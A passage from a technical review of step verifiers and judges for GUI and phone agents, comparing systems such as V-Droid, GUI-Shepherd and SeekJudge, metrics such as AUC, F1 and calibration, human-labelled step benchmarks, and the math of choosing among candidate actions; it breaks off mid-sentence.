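The success rate on AndroidWorld rose each round, from 15.0% to 37.5%, 47.4% and finally 59.5%. Dai and colleagues also tested the final agent on two benchmarks whose apps they had excluded from the training data.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Were its apps excluded from training? | Best earlier agent | V-Droid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 116 | No | 54.3% | 59.5% |
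| AndroidLab | 138 | Yes | 36.2% | 38.3% |
| MobileAgentBench | 100 | Yes | 40.0% | 49.0% |

V-Droid kept its lead on unfamiliar apps, although its lead on AndroidLab was about three tasks. Success rates were lower on these apps, but the benchmarks differ in difficulty, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of unfamiliarity. Newer agents have surpassed these scores.

Comparisons within the same design give more lasting evidence. With an untrained Llama-3.1-8B as the verifier, the agent completed none of the AndroidWorld tasks. With GPT-4 as the verifier, it completed 34.5%, and GPT-4 often gave high scores to several actions or low scores to all of them. With a Llama-3.1-8B verifier trained on pairs from 1,100 steps, the agent completed 47.4%. Training therefore made a small model better at this job than a larger model without that training, although GPT-4 dates from 2023 and its result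 is a poor guide to how well current prompted judges perform.

The team also trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same steps to choose actions in two other ways. It completed 35.8% of tasks when it wrote the number of the best action on the list, and 27.4% when it wrote the action itself. This supports the idea that checking is easier than proposing, but the verifier also benefited from dozens of training pairs per step.

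Two features of V-Droid limit how far these results apply to multimodal agents. It reads the interface as text and receives no screenshot, so it fails tasks that require looking at an image and never has to work out from pixels whether a tap lands on the right button. It relied on GPT-4 to summarise what had happened after each step. Success on AndroidWorld fell from 59.5% to 46.1% when simple rules produced the summaries, and to 40.0% with only a list of past actions, so part of V-Droid's success depended on GPT-4.

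### Four critics that read the screenshot

Several teams have trained verifiers on screenshots. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025) paid for human labels in *GUI-Shepherd*, while Wanyan and colleagues' GUI-Critic-R1 and the GAIA critic were trained mostly on automatic ones. GUI-Actor's verifier only checks that a click lands on the element an instruction describes.

| Verifier | Wrong actions | Input | Training objective | Result in its own paper |
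|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Shepherd | An agent's own actions, labelled by people | Instruction, screenshot, action | Write a rationale, then the correct label | AndroidWorld tasks completed: 32.8% → 37.9% |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | A model's actions that differ from the recording, filtered by GPT-4o | Instruction, history, screenshot, action | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | AndroidWorld tasks completed: 22.4% → 27.6% |
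| GAIA critic | Agents' actions that differ from the recording | Instruction, history, screenshot, action | Predict one token, "correct" or "wrong" | GUI-Odyssey steps that match the recording: 32.9% → 47.8% |
| GUI-Actor's verifier | Other elements and random points | Description of one element, screenshot with a red circle | Predict one token, "True" or "False" | ScreenSpot-Pro clicks on the right element: 40.7% → 44.2% |

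The results are on different scales. GAIA's 15-point gain is numerically the largest, but it measures how many single steps match a recording, and an agent can match many more steps without finishing many more tasks.

GUI-Shepherd, GAIA and GUI-Actor all train with cross-entropy, a loss that treats each action separately:

loss = −log p for a right action, and −log(1 − p) for a wrong one

Here p is the probability the verifier gives to "right". With p at 0.85 for tap B and 0.55 for tap C, the losses are 0.16 and 0.80. The verifier already ranks the two taps correctly, but training still pushes C's probability down because it is far from zero. Unlike V-Droid's loss, cross-entropy trains each score to estimate the probability that an action is right, which helps when even the best candidate may be wrong. However, these estimates depend on the mix of right and wrong actions in the training data.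 These datasets contain roughly equal numbers of each, and a policy in use may produce quite a different ratio.

For GUI-Shepherd, Chen and colleagues collected 52,000 actions, half from full runs in AndroidWorld and half from single steps in AndroidControl, a dataset of recorded phone tasks. Annotators marked each action as helpful or harmful to the task, and the team discarded any marked "unsure". GPT-4o wrote only the rationales.

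The team trained verifiers on labels of different quality to test whether paying people to label steps was worthwhile. Labels from GPT-4o were 86% accurate with a basic prompt and 92% with a better one, compared with 98% for people. The resulting verifiers judged 86.3%, 89.7% and 94.9% of held-out steps correctly. On AndroidWorld, the agent completed 38 of 116 tasks without a verifier and 39, 40 and 42 with these three. More accurate labels led to more completed tasks, as expected, but differences of one or two tasks could easily be chance. The version behind the paper's main result completed 44, but half of its training data came from the test environment, so this result doesn't show how well it would work on unfamiliar apps.

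Another comparison in the paper casts doubt on how much the training contributed. On AndroidControl, the policy chose the recorded type of action, such as a tap or a scroll, in 77.4% of steps. The figure rose to 80.8% when the policy ranked three of its own candidates by its internal probabilities, and to 81.1% when GUI-Shepherd ranked three candidates. Most of the gain on this measure came from considering several candidates, which required no verifier training.

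Wanyan and colleagues trained **GUI-Critic-R1** on only about 11,000 examples, but with a more elaborate procedure. The critic judges the action and, if it is wrong, suggests a better one. It first learns by imitating examples written by larger models. Wu and colleagues tell GPT-4o which kind of error an example contains before it explains the error, but Wanyan and colleagues withhold the answer from the larger models, because a model that knows the verdict may justify it without really checking the action. They keep only explanations with the right verdict and suggestion.

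The critic is then trained with reinforcement learning. It writes six answers for each example, and each answer scores up to 0.8 for a correct verdict, 0.1 for a useful suggestion and 0.1 for the right format. Suppose two answers score 1.0, two score 0.9 because their suggestions are poor, and two score 0.1 because only their format is right. The average is 0.67, so training makes the first four answers more likely and the last two less likely, without anyone having to specify what good reasoning looks like. In the AndroidWorld test, the critic sent its feedback to the agent, which could then revise its action. The gain from 22.4% to 27.6% therefore reflects the quality of both the verdicts and the suggestions, and does not measure how well the critic selects among several candidates.

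In GAIA, Wang and colleagues argue that a quick judgement of right or wrong doesn't need written reasoning. Their critic that answers in one word judged 83.2% of test actions correctly, compared with 70.8% for a version trained by reinforcement learning to reason first. But the one-word version learned from about 270,000 examples and the reasoning version from only 30,000, so the comparison can't show whether leaving out the reasoning made the difference. Chen and colleagues found that including reasoning helped slightly, by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points on AndroidControl.

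**GUI-Actor**'s click verifier learned from 730,000 examples, the most of the four, because its labels took almost no effort to produce. It receives neither the overall task nor the history. Given the description "12 June", it could tell tap B from tap C. Given "the Search button", it should approve tap A, because the circle is on that button and the verifier has no information that the date is still wrong.

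### Wrong examples limit what a verifier can recognise

To test whether realistic mistakes matter, Wanyan and colleagues replaced their sampled wrong actions with randomly substituted ones and retrained the critic. Its accuracy on new instructions was 50.5%, compared with 69.2% for the standard version and 54.9% for the model before any training. Random guessing would score 50%. A critic can reject most random substitutions because they are unrelated to the task, but it can't reject tap A or tap C that way, since both are relevant to booking a hotel.

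The drop may overstate the effect. The critic's suggestions also fell from 52.4% correct to 1.2%, so the training run may have failed in some broader way.

V-Droid and GUI-Actor both get useful verifiers from wrong examples that are easy to generate, because those examples resemble what each verifier later has to judge. V-Droid scores every action on the list, including dozens of irrelevant ones, and trains on those same actions. Its training pairs would always include Tap C alongside the easy cases. GUI-Actor's verifier has to reject misplaced clicks, which its random training points imitate. But GUI-Critic-R1 judges actions that a policy has already selected as plausible, so it needs plausible mistakes in training.

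Once the GAIA critic filters an agent's candidate actions, the remaining errors are often actions that the critic rated highest. Wang and colleagues collected about 80,000 right and wrong actions that agents took under the critic's guidance, added them to the training data and trained a second version of the critic. The share of GUI-Odyssey steps on which the agent's action matched the recorded one rose from 47.8% to 50.2%, although the critic's accuracy on a general test set increased only from 83.2% to 83.6%. This fits the idea that a few well-chosen mistakes matter more for selection than average accuracy does, but the paper reports only two rounds of training.

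Some mistakes may be missing from the data. The eight types of action that Wang and colleagues list do not include "done", so their examples don't directly teach the critic when a task is finished. V-Droid includes "complete task" among its candidates at every step, so each step where the task should continue provides a training pair in which stopping is the wrong action. Wrong typing actions are rare even where a dataset includes them. In a sample of 300 wrong actions from the GAIA data, 64% were clicks and 4% were typing.

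## How is discrimination measured, and what do the step-level benchmarks show?

Some of the trained critics' results, such as tasks finished or actions that match a recording, depend on the policy as well as the critic, so they are poor measures of the verifier alone. Discrimination is how reliably a verifier scores right actions above wrong ones. It needs its own measures, and some common ones can make a verifier look competent when it chooses no better than chance.

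### Eight scored taps

Suppose a weak verifier scores the four taps on the booking page. Someone then sets the date to 12 June by hand, and the verifier scores four taps on the updated screen. Three of these are right, because the agent can search immediately or close the calendar first.

| Step | Tap | Verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: "Search", with the old date | Wrong | 0.60 |
| 1 | B: the 12 under June | Right | 0.40 |
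| 1 | C: the 12 under May | Wrong | 0.30 |
| 1 | D: the arrow for later months | Wrong | 0.20 |
| 2 | E: "Search", with the new date | Right | 0.95 |
| 2 | F: "Flexible dates", which drops the chosen date | Wrong | 0.90 |
| 2 | G: "Done", which closes the calendar | Right | 0.85 |
| 2 | H: blank space, which also closes the calendar | Right | 0.70 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the verifier accepts A, E, F, G and H, and rejects B, C and D.

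| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, or recall | Share of right actions accepted | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| False positive rate | Share of wrong actions accepted | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Precision | Share of accepted actions that are right | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Precision on errors | Share of rejected actions that are wrong | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Recall on errors | Share of wrong actions rejected | 2 of 4 | 50% |
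| F1 on errors | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), both on errors | 2 × 0.67 × 0.50 / 1.17 | 57% |
| AUC, both steps pooled | Share of all right–wrong pairs in the right order | 12 of 16 | 0.75 |
| Pairwise accuracy within steps | The same, for pairs from one step | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Top-1 accuracy | Share of steps where the highest-scoring action is right | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Expected calibration error | Average gap between scores and the share of right actions | See below | 0.14 |

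Precision depends on the policy as well as the verifier. If the policy had proposed 40 wrong taps instead of four and the verifier still accepted half of them, its precision would fall from 60% to 13% (3 of 23). The true and false positive rates would not change.

The true and false positive rates change with the threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.65 would reject tap A and halve the false positive rate, and raising it to 0.92 would reject everything except E. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn right action scores above a randomly drawn wrong one, with a tie counting as half.

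### A good AUC can hide random choices

This verifier is no better than random tapping at choosing actions, even though its AUC is 0.75. The agent would tap A on the first screen, which is wrong, and E on the second, which is right, for a success rate of 50%. Random tapping would succeed 25% of the time on the first screen and 75% on the second, which also averages 50%.

The pooled AUC is high because nine of the 16 pairs compare a right tap on the second screen with a wrong tap on the first. The verifier orders all nine correctly, but the agent never has to choose between taps on different screens. A program that gave every tap on the first screen 0.4 and every tap on the second 0.8 would also have a pooled AUC of 0.75.

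*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), a work on text-only reasoning, splits the pooled figure into two parts:

pooled AUC = λ × AUC within groups + (1 − λ) × AUC between groups

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs that come from the same group. In the example, each step is a group, so the sum is 0.375 × 0.50 + 0.625 × 0.90 = 0.75. Only the within-group part affects which action the agent executes. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) reports both figures for computer programs and attributes the gap between them to ranking problems by difficulty.

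In real data, pooled AUC can be much higher than AUC within a task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) tested models that predict from the start of an agent's run whether it will fail. Their AUC was 0.73–0.75 when all runs were pooled, but 0.50–0.54 when comparing only runs by the same agent at the same task. A score based only on how often each agent failed each task reached 0.945 pooled and exactly 0.5 in the same-agent, same-task comparison.

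Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found the same problem when a judge had to pick from a set. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 chat prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but only at 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks, and captured 21% of the gain that perfect picks would have brought over random ones. Ties were part of the cause, since GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave equal scores in two-thirds of comparisons. In a separate test with two answers at a time, asking for a direct comparison raised the captured gain from 21% to 61%.

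### Calibration is a separate property

Researchers measure calibration by sorting actions into bins by score and comparing each bin's average score with its share of right actions. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of actions in each bin. With two bins split at 0.5, the three low-scoring taps (B, C and D) have an average score of 0.30 and 33% are right, a gap of 0.03. The five high-scoring taps have an average score of 0.80, but only 60% are right, a gap of 0.20. The weighted average gap is 0.14. Real evaluations need far more than eight actions and usually use more bins. The result also depends partly on where the bins are divided.

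A verifier can be well calibrated and still choose badly. If a quarter of the possible taps on one screen are right and three quarters of those on another are, a verifier that scores every tap 0.25 on the first screen and 0.75 on the second is perfectly calibrated, but its choices on each screen are random. A verifier can also choose well while being poorly calibrated. This could happen with V-Droid, because its training fixes only the differences between scores.

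Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) nevertheless argue in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* that better calibration improves selection. On mathematics problems, their verifier was better calibrated than strong alternatives and raised accuracy with 64 candidates by up to 6%. But because it reads all the candidates together, it can change their order as well as the scale of their scores, and the improvement in selection must come from the change in order.

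Kim and colleagues also check calibration on the selected answers alone. This matters for any rule that relies on the selected action's score, because picking the highest score favours actions the verifier has overrated. In the example, the selected taps A and E have an average score of 0.78, but only one of them is right.

### Four benchmarks with human labels

Four recent benchmarks provide human labels for the steps of agents' runs. Three cover agents that use screens: *CUARewardBench* (2025), CUAStepBench, introduced in *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), and the benchmark described in *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The fourth, *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), covers text-only agents that call tools such as search engines and customer databases.

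| Benchmark | Setting | Size | Label for each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUARewardBench | Linux desktop | 346 key steps from 272 runs | Good or bad |
| CUAStepBench | Phones, desktops and websites | 5,634 steps from 278 runs | Correct or incorrect |
| OSWorld-Pro | Linux desktops | 67,264 labels across 305 tasks | Subgoal, feasibility, progress, completion |
| AgentProcessBench | Text-only tools | 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs | Right, neutral or wrong |

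All four benchmarks label the actions that an agent executed, so each step has only one labelled action. Because there are no right–wrong pairs within a step, λ is zero, and the benchmarks cannot show whether a verifier would rank tap B above tap A. That requires several labelled candidates for the same screen, which only a few comparisons of verifiers provide. The four benchmarks do show how well judges tell good steps from bad ones in general, and which steps they judge less accurately.

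In most of these tests, the judges also see the rest of the run, or at least the screen that followed the action, neither of which a verifier has before a tap.

The labels differ in reliability. For OSWorld-Pro, 25 annotators and reviewers worked for more than 5,000 hours, and each annotator spent 5 to 20 hours on a task. A reviewer independently labelled the same run as the annotator, and then the two compared their answers. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.847 to 0.987 depending on the label. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

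In AgentProcessBench, two experts labelled each run and agreed on 89.1% of steps (kappa 0.767). They could consult labels from three language models, which might have influenced them. A separate group relabelled 100 runs without that help and matched the original labels on 84% of steps. Fan, Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' labels mainly made the work easier, although the lower agreement is also consistent with some influence on the experts.

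For CUAStepBench, one annotator checked every label twice. OpenAI's coding agent Codex flagged 51 labels as suspicious, and two people reviewed them, which led to 12 corrections and the removal of seven disputed cases. An independent expert who judged the final runs without seeing the labels agreed with 80.9% of the whole-run verdicts. Wan and colleagues report no matching figure for single steps, so the highest accuracy a judge could reach on them is unclear.

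### When nine steps in ten are right

Only about 500 of CUAStepBench's 5,634 labelled steps are errors. A judge that approved every step would be about 91% accurate but catch no errors. Wan and colleagues therefore report F1 on error steps, which is zero for that judge. A judge that flagged every step as an error would have 100% recall and 9% precision, for an F1 of about 16%.

The paper's own judge, SeekJudge, divides the work among four roles. Two turn each step into a short text entry saying what the action hit and how the screen changed. A third reads the resulting timeline and generates questions about particular screenshots, and the fourth answers them by examining one screenshot at a time. The trained version, SeekJudge-9B, uses one small model for all four roles.

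*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (October 2026) has the newest results on the same benchmark. In the table below, the last two columns are estimates that assume exactly 500 errors. CUAJudge, StainFlow and OS-Themis are other judging systems that the two teams ran for comparison.

| Judge | Model | Precision on errors | Recall on errors | F1 on errors | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted |
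|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash | 48.7% | 43.0% | 45.7% | 96% | 57% |
| Adaptive groups | Qwen3.6-27B | 30.9% | 57.0% | 40.1% | 88% | 43% |
| SeekJudge | SeekJudge-9B | 44.5% | 33.1% | 38.0% | 96% | 67% |
| CUAJudge | GPT-5-mini | 49.5% | 30.6% | 37.9% | 97% | 69% |
| StainFlow | Qwen3.6-27B | 11.2% | 88.7% | 20.0% | 32% | 11% |
| OS-Themis | Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.0% | 14.2% | 15.5% | 93% | 86% |

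The adaptive-group judge has the highest F1 in its own paper, but that comparison omits the large-model version of SeekJudge, which has an F1 of 45.7%. Neither judge is clearly better, because SeekJudge raises fewer false alarms but the adaptive-group judge catches more errors. For a judge that only accepts or rejects, AUC is the average of the true positive rate and one minus the false positive rate. The adaptive-group judge has a slightly higher AUC, at about 0.72 against 0.69. SeekJudge has the higher F1 because, when errors are rare, even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms.

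The best F1 is still low. Every judge in the table except StainFlow accepts more than two-fifths of the wrong steps, and StainFlow rejects about two-thirds of the right ones. Wan and colleagues deliberately made the benchmark difficult by keeping runs whose outcome an early version of SeekJudge could not determine confidently. Ordinary runs may be easier to judge, but a verifier that compares several plausible taps may also be judging mostly difficult cases.

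### Hard steps and changing thresholds

CUARewardBench avoids the imbalance with 182 good steps and 164 bad ones, so a judge that approved everything would be 53% accurate. The steps come from runs by seven agents, whose success rates range from 25.9% to 50.8% on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Annotators looked for good steps that an agent was unlikely to choose and bad steps that looked reasonable. Tap A in the booking example would be a natural choice of bad step, because it seems sensible but does serious damage.

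The best judge in the original test, GLM-4.5V, was 67.9% accurate. Later results are higher, although GPT-5 and Qwen3.6-27B are no longer among the strongest models.

| Judge | Prompt or method | Good steps accepted | Bad steps accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Run up to the step | 95.1% | 63.4% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Whole run | 69.8% | 28.0% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5 | Run up to the step | 92.3% | 38.4% | 77.7% |
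| GPT-5 | Whole run | 64.8% | 14.0% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Adaptive groups | 88.5% | 26.8% | 81.2% |

Changing GPT-5's prompt cut the share of bad steps it accepted from 38% to 14%, but GPT-5 also rejected many more good steps, and overall accuracy changed by less than three points. The whole-run prompt supplies later evidence and asks the judge to look for redundant steps and the first error, and either difference could have made GPT-5 stricter. An instruction can therefore change how strict a judge is, much as moving a threshold would. When two judges are compared at one operating point each, the difference between them may partly reflect how strict their prompts are.

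*CUARewardBench* also tests a voting rule that gives a verdict only when three combinations of model and prompt agree. The rule is right on 81.7% of the steps it labels good and 85.1% of those it labels bad, but the published rates imply that it gives no verdict on about 55% of steps. Developers filtering training data can discard these uncertain cases, but an agent on a booking page must still choose an action.

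The adaptive-group method gets its improvement by gathering more context. It divides a finished run into groups of consecutive actions that serve the same subgoal, such as opening the settings or filling a column. A critic scores each action for whether it worked and whether it advanced the subgoal. It then scores the whole group for its contribution to the task, and revises the group scores after considering all the groups together:

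final score = action score × (0.1 + 0.9 × group score)

For example, an efficient tap with an action score of 0.8 in a group that also scores 0.8 gets a combined score of 0.66, which is above the 0.5 needed for the method to accept it. The same tap in a group that proved redundant and scored 0.2 gets 0.22. The method can therefore reject a well-aimed tap in the wrong menu. Using the action scores alone lowered accuracy from 81.2% to 76.3%, and replacing the groups with fixed windows of five screenshots lowered it to 73.4%.

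The method scores 81.2% on CUARewardBench, the best published result, but much of the context it uses comes from actions after the step being judged, so it can't choose the next tap as it stands.

### Judges recognise completion better than progress

OSWorld-Pro divides each task into an average of nine subgoals, which the agent must complete in order. Annotators marked which subgoal each step targeted, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. The progress label is closest to what a step verifier has to predict.

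Wang, Zhang and colleagues used macro-F1 to compare OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the human labels. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no", so the rarer answer counts as much as the more common one. The researchers scored each question only where the judge had answered the earlier ones correctly. The human scores come from the reviewers' independent labels.

| Question | Agreement between people (kappa) | Human macro-F1 | GPT-5.6 Sol macro-F1 |
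|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does the step target? | 0.987 | 98.4% | 97.0% |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 0.847 | 91.6% | 61.9% |
| Does the step make progress? | 0.869 | 94.1% | 74.7% |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 0.940 | 97.6% | 94.3% |

The judge recognises completed subgoals nearly as well as people do, because the screen often shows the result. It is 19 points behind them on progress and 30 points behind on feasibility. Its macro-F1 of 61.9% on feasibility is a modest improvement over always answering "feasible", which would score about 46% if 15.3% of the correct answers were "not feasible", as in the human labels overall.

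Longer reasoning improved judgments of completion and progress, but not of feasibility. With no written reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol labeled 9.7% of cases infeasible. At the maximum reasoning setting, that share fell to 5.1%, further from the human figure, and macro-F1 fell from 67.5% to 61.9%. The extra reasoning apparently made the model more likely to conclude that a route existed. A verifier with that tendency could keep approving taps in a menu that doesn't contain the required option.

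The text-only results in AgentProcessBench show that judges also struggle with steps that are neither clearly useful nor clearly harmful. The benchmark's runs come from five models attempting the same 200 tasks. The best of 20 judges, Google's Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps. Labelling every step "right" would have matched roughly 63%. The strongest judges used the "right" label too often and were least accurate on neutral steps, which they commonly labelled "right". This is one form of agreement bias, the tendency to approve what an agent did.

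Finding the first mistake was even harder. Gemini identified the first wrong step, or correctly found no error, in 65.8% of runs. An agent needs the warning at that first step because, by the time a chain of errors is obvious, it may already have taken an action such as booking a hotel.

### Sources of error

In *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, the researchers sorted their critic's 65 mistakes on CUARewardBench by cause:

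| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge of the application | 41.5% | Treating the password manager as the place to change cookie settings |
| Misreading the screen or an interaction | 23.1% | Wrongly taking a slider to be at its maximum |
| Overlooking part of the instruction | 18.5% | Ignoring a required time range or number |
| Overrating a group of actions | 16.9% | Approving the resizing of one layer when the task was to resize the whole image |

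The original CUARewardBench analysis covered 53 errors that GLM-4.5V made when judging whole runs. Faulty reasoning caused 35.8% of them, misread screens 30.2% and missing knowledge 15.1%. In one case, the model recognised that an agent had correctly set a comma as the decimal separator, but then reached the opposite conclusion as it kept reasoning. Missing knowledge caused a larger share of errors in the newer analysis, but the two analyses used different models, categories and kinds of judgement, so this doesn't establish a trend. The larger share is consistent with the difference between the tasks, because a final screen may show that a setting has changed, whereas judging a tap on the way there requires knowing where the setting is.

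More screenshots can also make a judge worse. Wan and colleagues tested a judge on 123 runs in which one screenshot was enough to tell whether the run had succeeded, and they always showed the judge that screenshot. Adding other screenshots from the same run lowered F1 from 68% to 61%, and the judge approved more failed runs. Adding meaningless images of the same size did not lower F1, so the likely cause is competing detail rather than input length. The experiment tested judgments of whole runs, but a step verifier given a long visual history could have the same problem.

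### What counts as a right step?

Comparing actions with a recording can distort test scores as well as training labels. In the worked example, taps E, G and H are all correct, but a recording would contain only one of them, so a verifier that preferred another would lose credit. Fixed checkpoints have the same weakness, because an agent can make progress without passing through them.

Even programs that check the final result can reject valid work, because nobody can list every acceptable outcome in advance. Wan and colleagues found 71 runs on which such programs and a Codex judge disagreed. A person who reviewed these runs without knowing which verdict came from Codex agreed with Codex on 48 of them.

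Human labels don't depend on a single demonstration, but the labellers still need a definition of a correct step. CUARewardBench counts a step as correct if it raises the probability that the task succeeds and incorrect if it lowers that probability. The probability depends partly on the agent, because a mistaken tap does little harm only if the agent will go back.

The benchmarks would probably treat tap D differently too. CUARewardBench would leave it out, because its annotators chose only steps with large effects and mostly excluded redundant ones. AgentProcessBench might label it neutral, and OSWorld-Pro would count it as making no progress. A judge could therefore score higher on one benchmark and lower on another by changing how it treats harmless detours.

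Some steps can't be clearly judged right or wrong until later. Wang, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a feasible subgoal that can look impossible until the agent finds an option hidden among unopened submenus. They also describe an edit that adds a new function to a program but introduces a bug, so judges could reasonably disagree about whether it is progress.

Judging a step in hindsight can also penalize a sensible choice. In a run from CUARewardBench, an agent looking for the "Do Not Track" setting in Chrome opened "Site settings", which may have been a reasonable place to look but turned out to be the wrong page. The adaptive-group critic classified the click as exploratory, which caps its score at 0.4, below the cut-off for a correct step.

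Benchmark designers also have to decide how to label the steps that follow a mistake. In AgentProcessBench, every later step that depends on an error also counts as wrong until the agent corrects the error or moves to an unrelated part of the task. If the agent searches from 5 June by mistake, opening one of the resulting hotels would also be wrong, even if the agent taps the hotel it intended to. This is sensible for choosing actions, because going back would be better. But one early mistake can cause many steps to be labelled wrong, so a judge that finds the mistake can score well on all the steps that follow.

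Fan, Chen and colleagues tested this rule by using judges' step labels to help choose among eight finished runs. Dropping the rule lowered success from 64.2% to 50.9% with one judge and from 58.5% to 52.8% with another, but raised it from 49.1% to 52.8% with a third. Judging by the percentages, the test had only 53 tasks, so each change is a difference of two to seven tasks.

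## How good must a verifier be before choosing among candidates helps?

On CUARewardBench, GPT-5 accepted 92% of good steps and 38% of bad ones when it judged each step from the run so far. Whether these judgments would help an agent choose its next tap also depends on how often the policy proposes the right action, how many candidates it proposes and how the agent uses the scores. Probability theory connects these factors, though most experiments that test the theory use only text.

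### Picking at random among accepted actions

The easiest selector to analyse accepts or rejects each of N candidates, then picks at random among the accepted ones. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives this selector's exact success rate from the right-action rate p (the share of the policy's samples that are right) and the verifier's true and false positive rates, t and f.

A sampled action is both right and accepted with probability tp, and both wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). The verifier therefore accepts a candidate with probability

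s = tp + f(1 − p)

and an accepted candidate is right with probability tp/s. The verifier rejects all N candidates with probability (1 − s)^N, which counts as a failure. The selector's success rate is then

success = (tp/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Adding candidates raises only the second factor, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one. As N grows, that factor approaches 1 and success approaches a ceiling of tp/s.

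| p | t | f | One candidate | Two | Four | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 54% | 72% | 81% | 82% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 54% | 64% | 66% | 66% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 54% | 59% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 18% | 28% | 38% | 43% |

In the second row, f rises from 0.3 to 0.7, as it might on an unfamiliar site where wrong taps look plausible. Most of the benefit disappears, although the verifier accepts right actions as often as before. In the third row, the verifier accepts right and wrong actions equally often, so choosing among even unlimited candidates works only as well as taking a single unfiltered sample.

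Filtering a single candidate lowers success, because the verifier sometimes rejects a right action and leaves no alternative. In Iyengar's test, a coding agent's success fell from 32.5% to 25.1% when a verifier filtered its only attempt. For this reason, *Verify to Amplify* (2026) distinguishes rejecting right steps, which can lead to an unnecessary "I don't know", from accepting wrong steps, which can lead to a wrong output. An agent that has to act could pick at random when the verifier rejects every candidate. This would bring the first row's one-candidate figure back to 60% and raise its two-candidate figure from 72% to 74%.

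### Where the help is smallest

The ceiling has a simpler form in odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

odds at the ceiling = (t/f) × p/(1 − p)

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, the verifier triples the odds of choosing a right action. A policy with p = 0.6 then chooses correctly 82% of the time, and one with p = 0.2 does so 43% of the time. Both gain a little over 20 percentage points, but the weaker policy is still wrong more often than not. At p = 0.05, success rises only to 14%.

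Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, also find a plateau that more sampling can't raise, and its height depends on t − f. In the notation used here, their result gives

gain at the ceiling = p(1 − p)(t − f)/s

Choosing among candidates helps little when the policy is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, or when the verifier can barely tell right actions from wrong ones.

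The odds also show why overall accuracy is a poor guide to a selector's quality. On CUARewardBench, GPT-5 was less accurate with a stricter whole-run prompt than with a more lenient one, but its t/f ratio was higher, at 4.6 compared with 2.4. If those rates applied to candidates for a single step, with p = 0.6, the ceiling would be 87% with the stricter prompt and 78% with the lenient one. The stricter prompt would need more candidates, because it would reject about a third of right actions.

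All these gains are relative to a random sample from the policy. Without a verifier, an agent would normally take its greedy action, which may be right more often than a random sample. If p is 0.6 but the greedy action is right 70% of the time, the verifier in the table's second row makes the agent worse, because the action it chooses is right at most 66% of the time. With t = 0.9 and many candidates, a verifier would need f below 0.58 to beat that greedy action, or below 0.34 if the greedy action were right 80% of the time.

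### When the independence assumption fails

The formula assumes that, on a given step, each candidate is an independent draw with the same three rates. If the rates differ between steps, the formula has to be applied to each step separately and the results averaged. Entering the average rates instead gives answers that are too optimistic.

Iyengar shows the size of the error with a small language model that answers mathematics problems correctly in 27% of attempts on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include at least one right answer 96% of the time. Using the measured success rate for each problem lowers that figure to 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

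*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) sampled 32 answers to each of 512 school maths questions and randomly reversed 10% of an exact checker's verdicts. About 21% of the answers were right, so a calculation using average rates puts the ceiling for selection at 70%. Selection actually picked a right answer for 53% of the questions. For 23% of the questions, none of the 32 answers was right, so no selector could have helped.

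Verifier errors can also repeat. For a third of the wrong answers in one of Iyengar's mathematics datasets, at least six of eight judges accepted the answer. Taking a majority of nine verdicts instead of one increased acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. The ratio t/f fell slightly, and the extra calls brought no useful gain. On graduate-level science questions, where fewer judges accepted wrong answers, taking nine verdicts raised success by 1.2 to 4.8 points.

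### Taking the highest score

Best-of-N uses the scores themselves, so it can pick tap B over tap C even when a yes-or-no filter would accept both. But it also gives more weight to extreme mistakes. The weak verifier in the previous section gave tap A 0.60 and tap B 0.40, so the agent succeeds only if B is sampled and A is not. If the policy proposes A 45% of the time and B 25% of the time, the chance of success falls from 25% with one sample to 8% with four and less than 1% with eight, because each extra sample is another chance for A to appear.

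Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that for any one question, best-of-N success depends only on p and the verifier's ROC curve. This is the curve of true against false positive rates whose area is the AUC. With two candidates, only that area matters:

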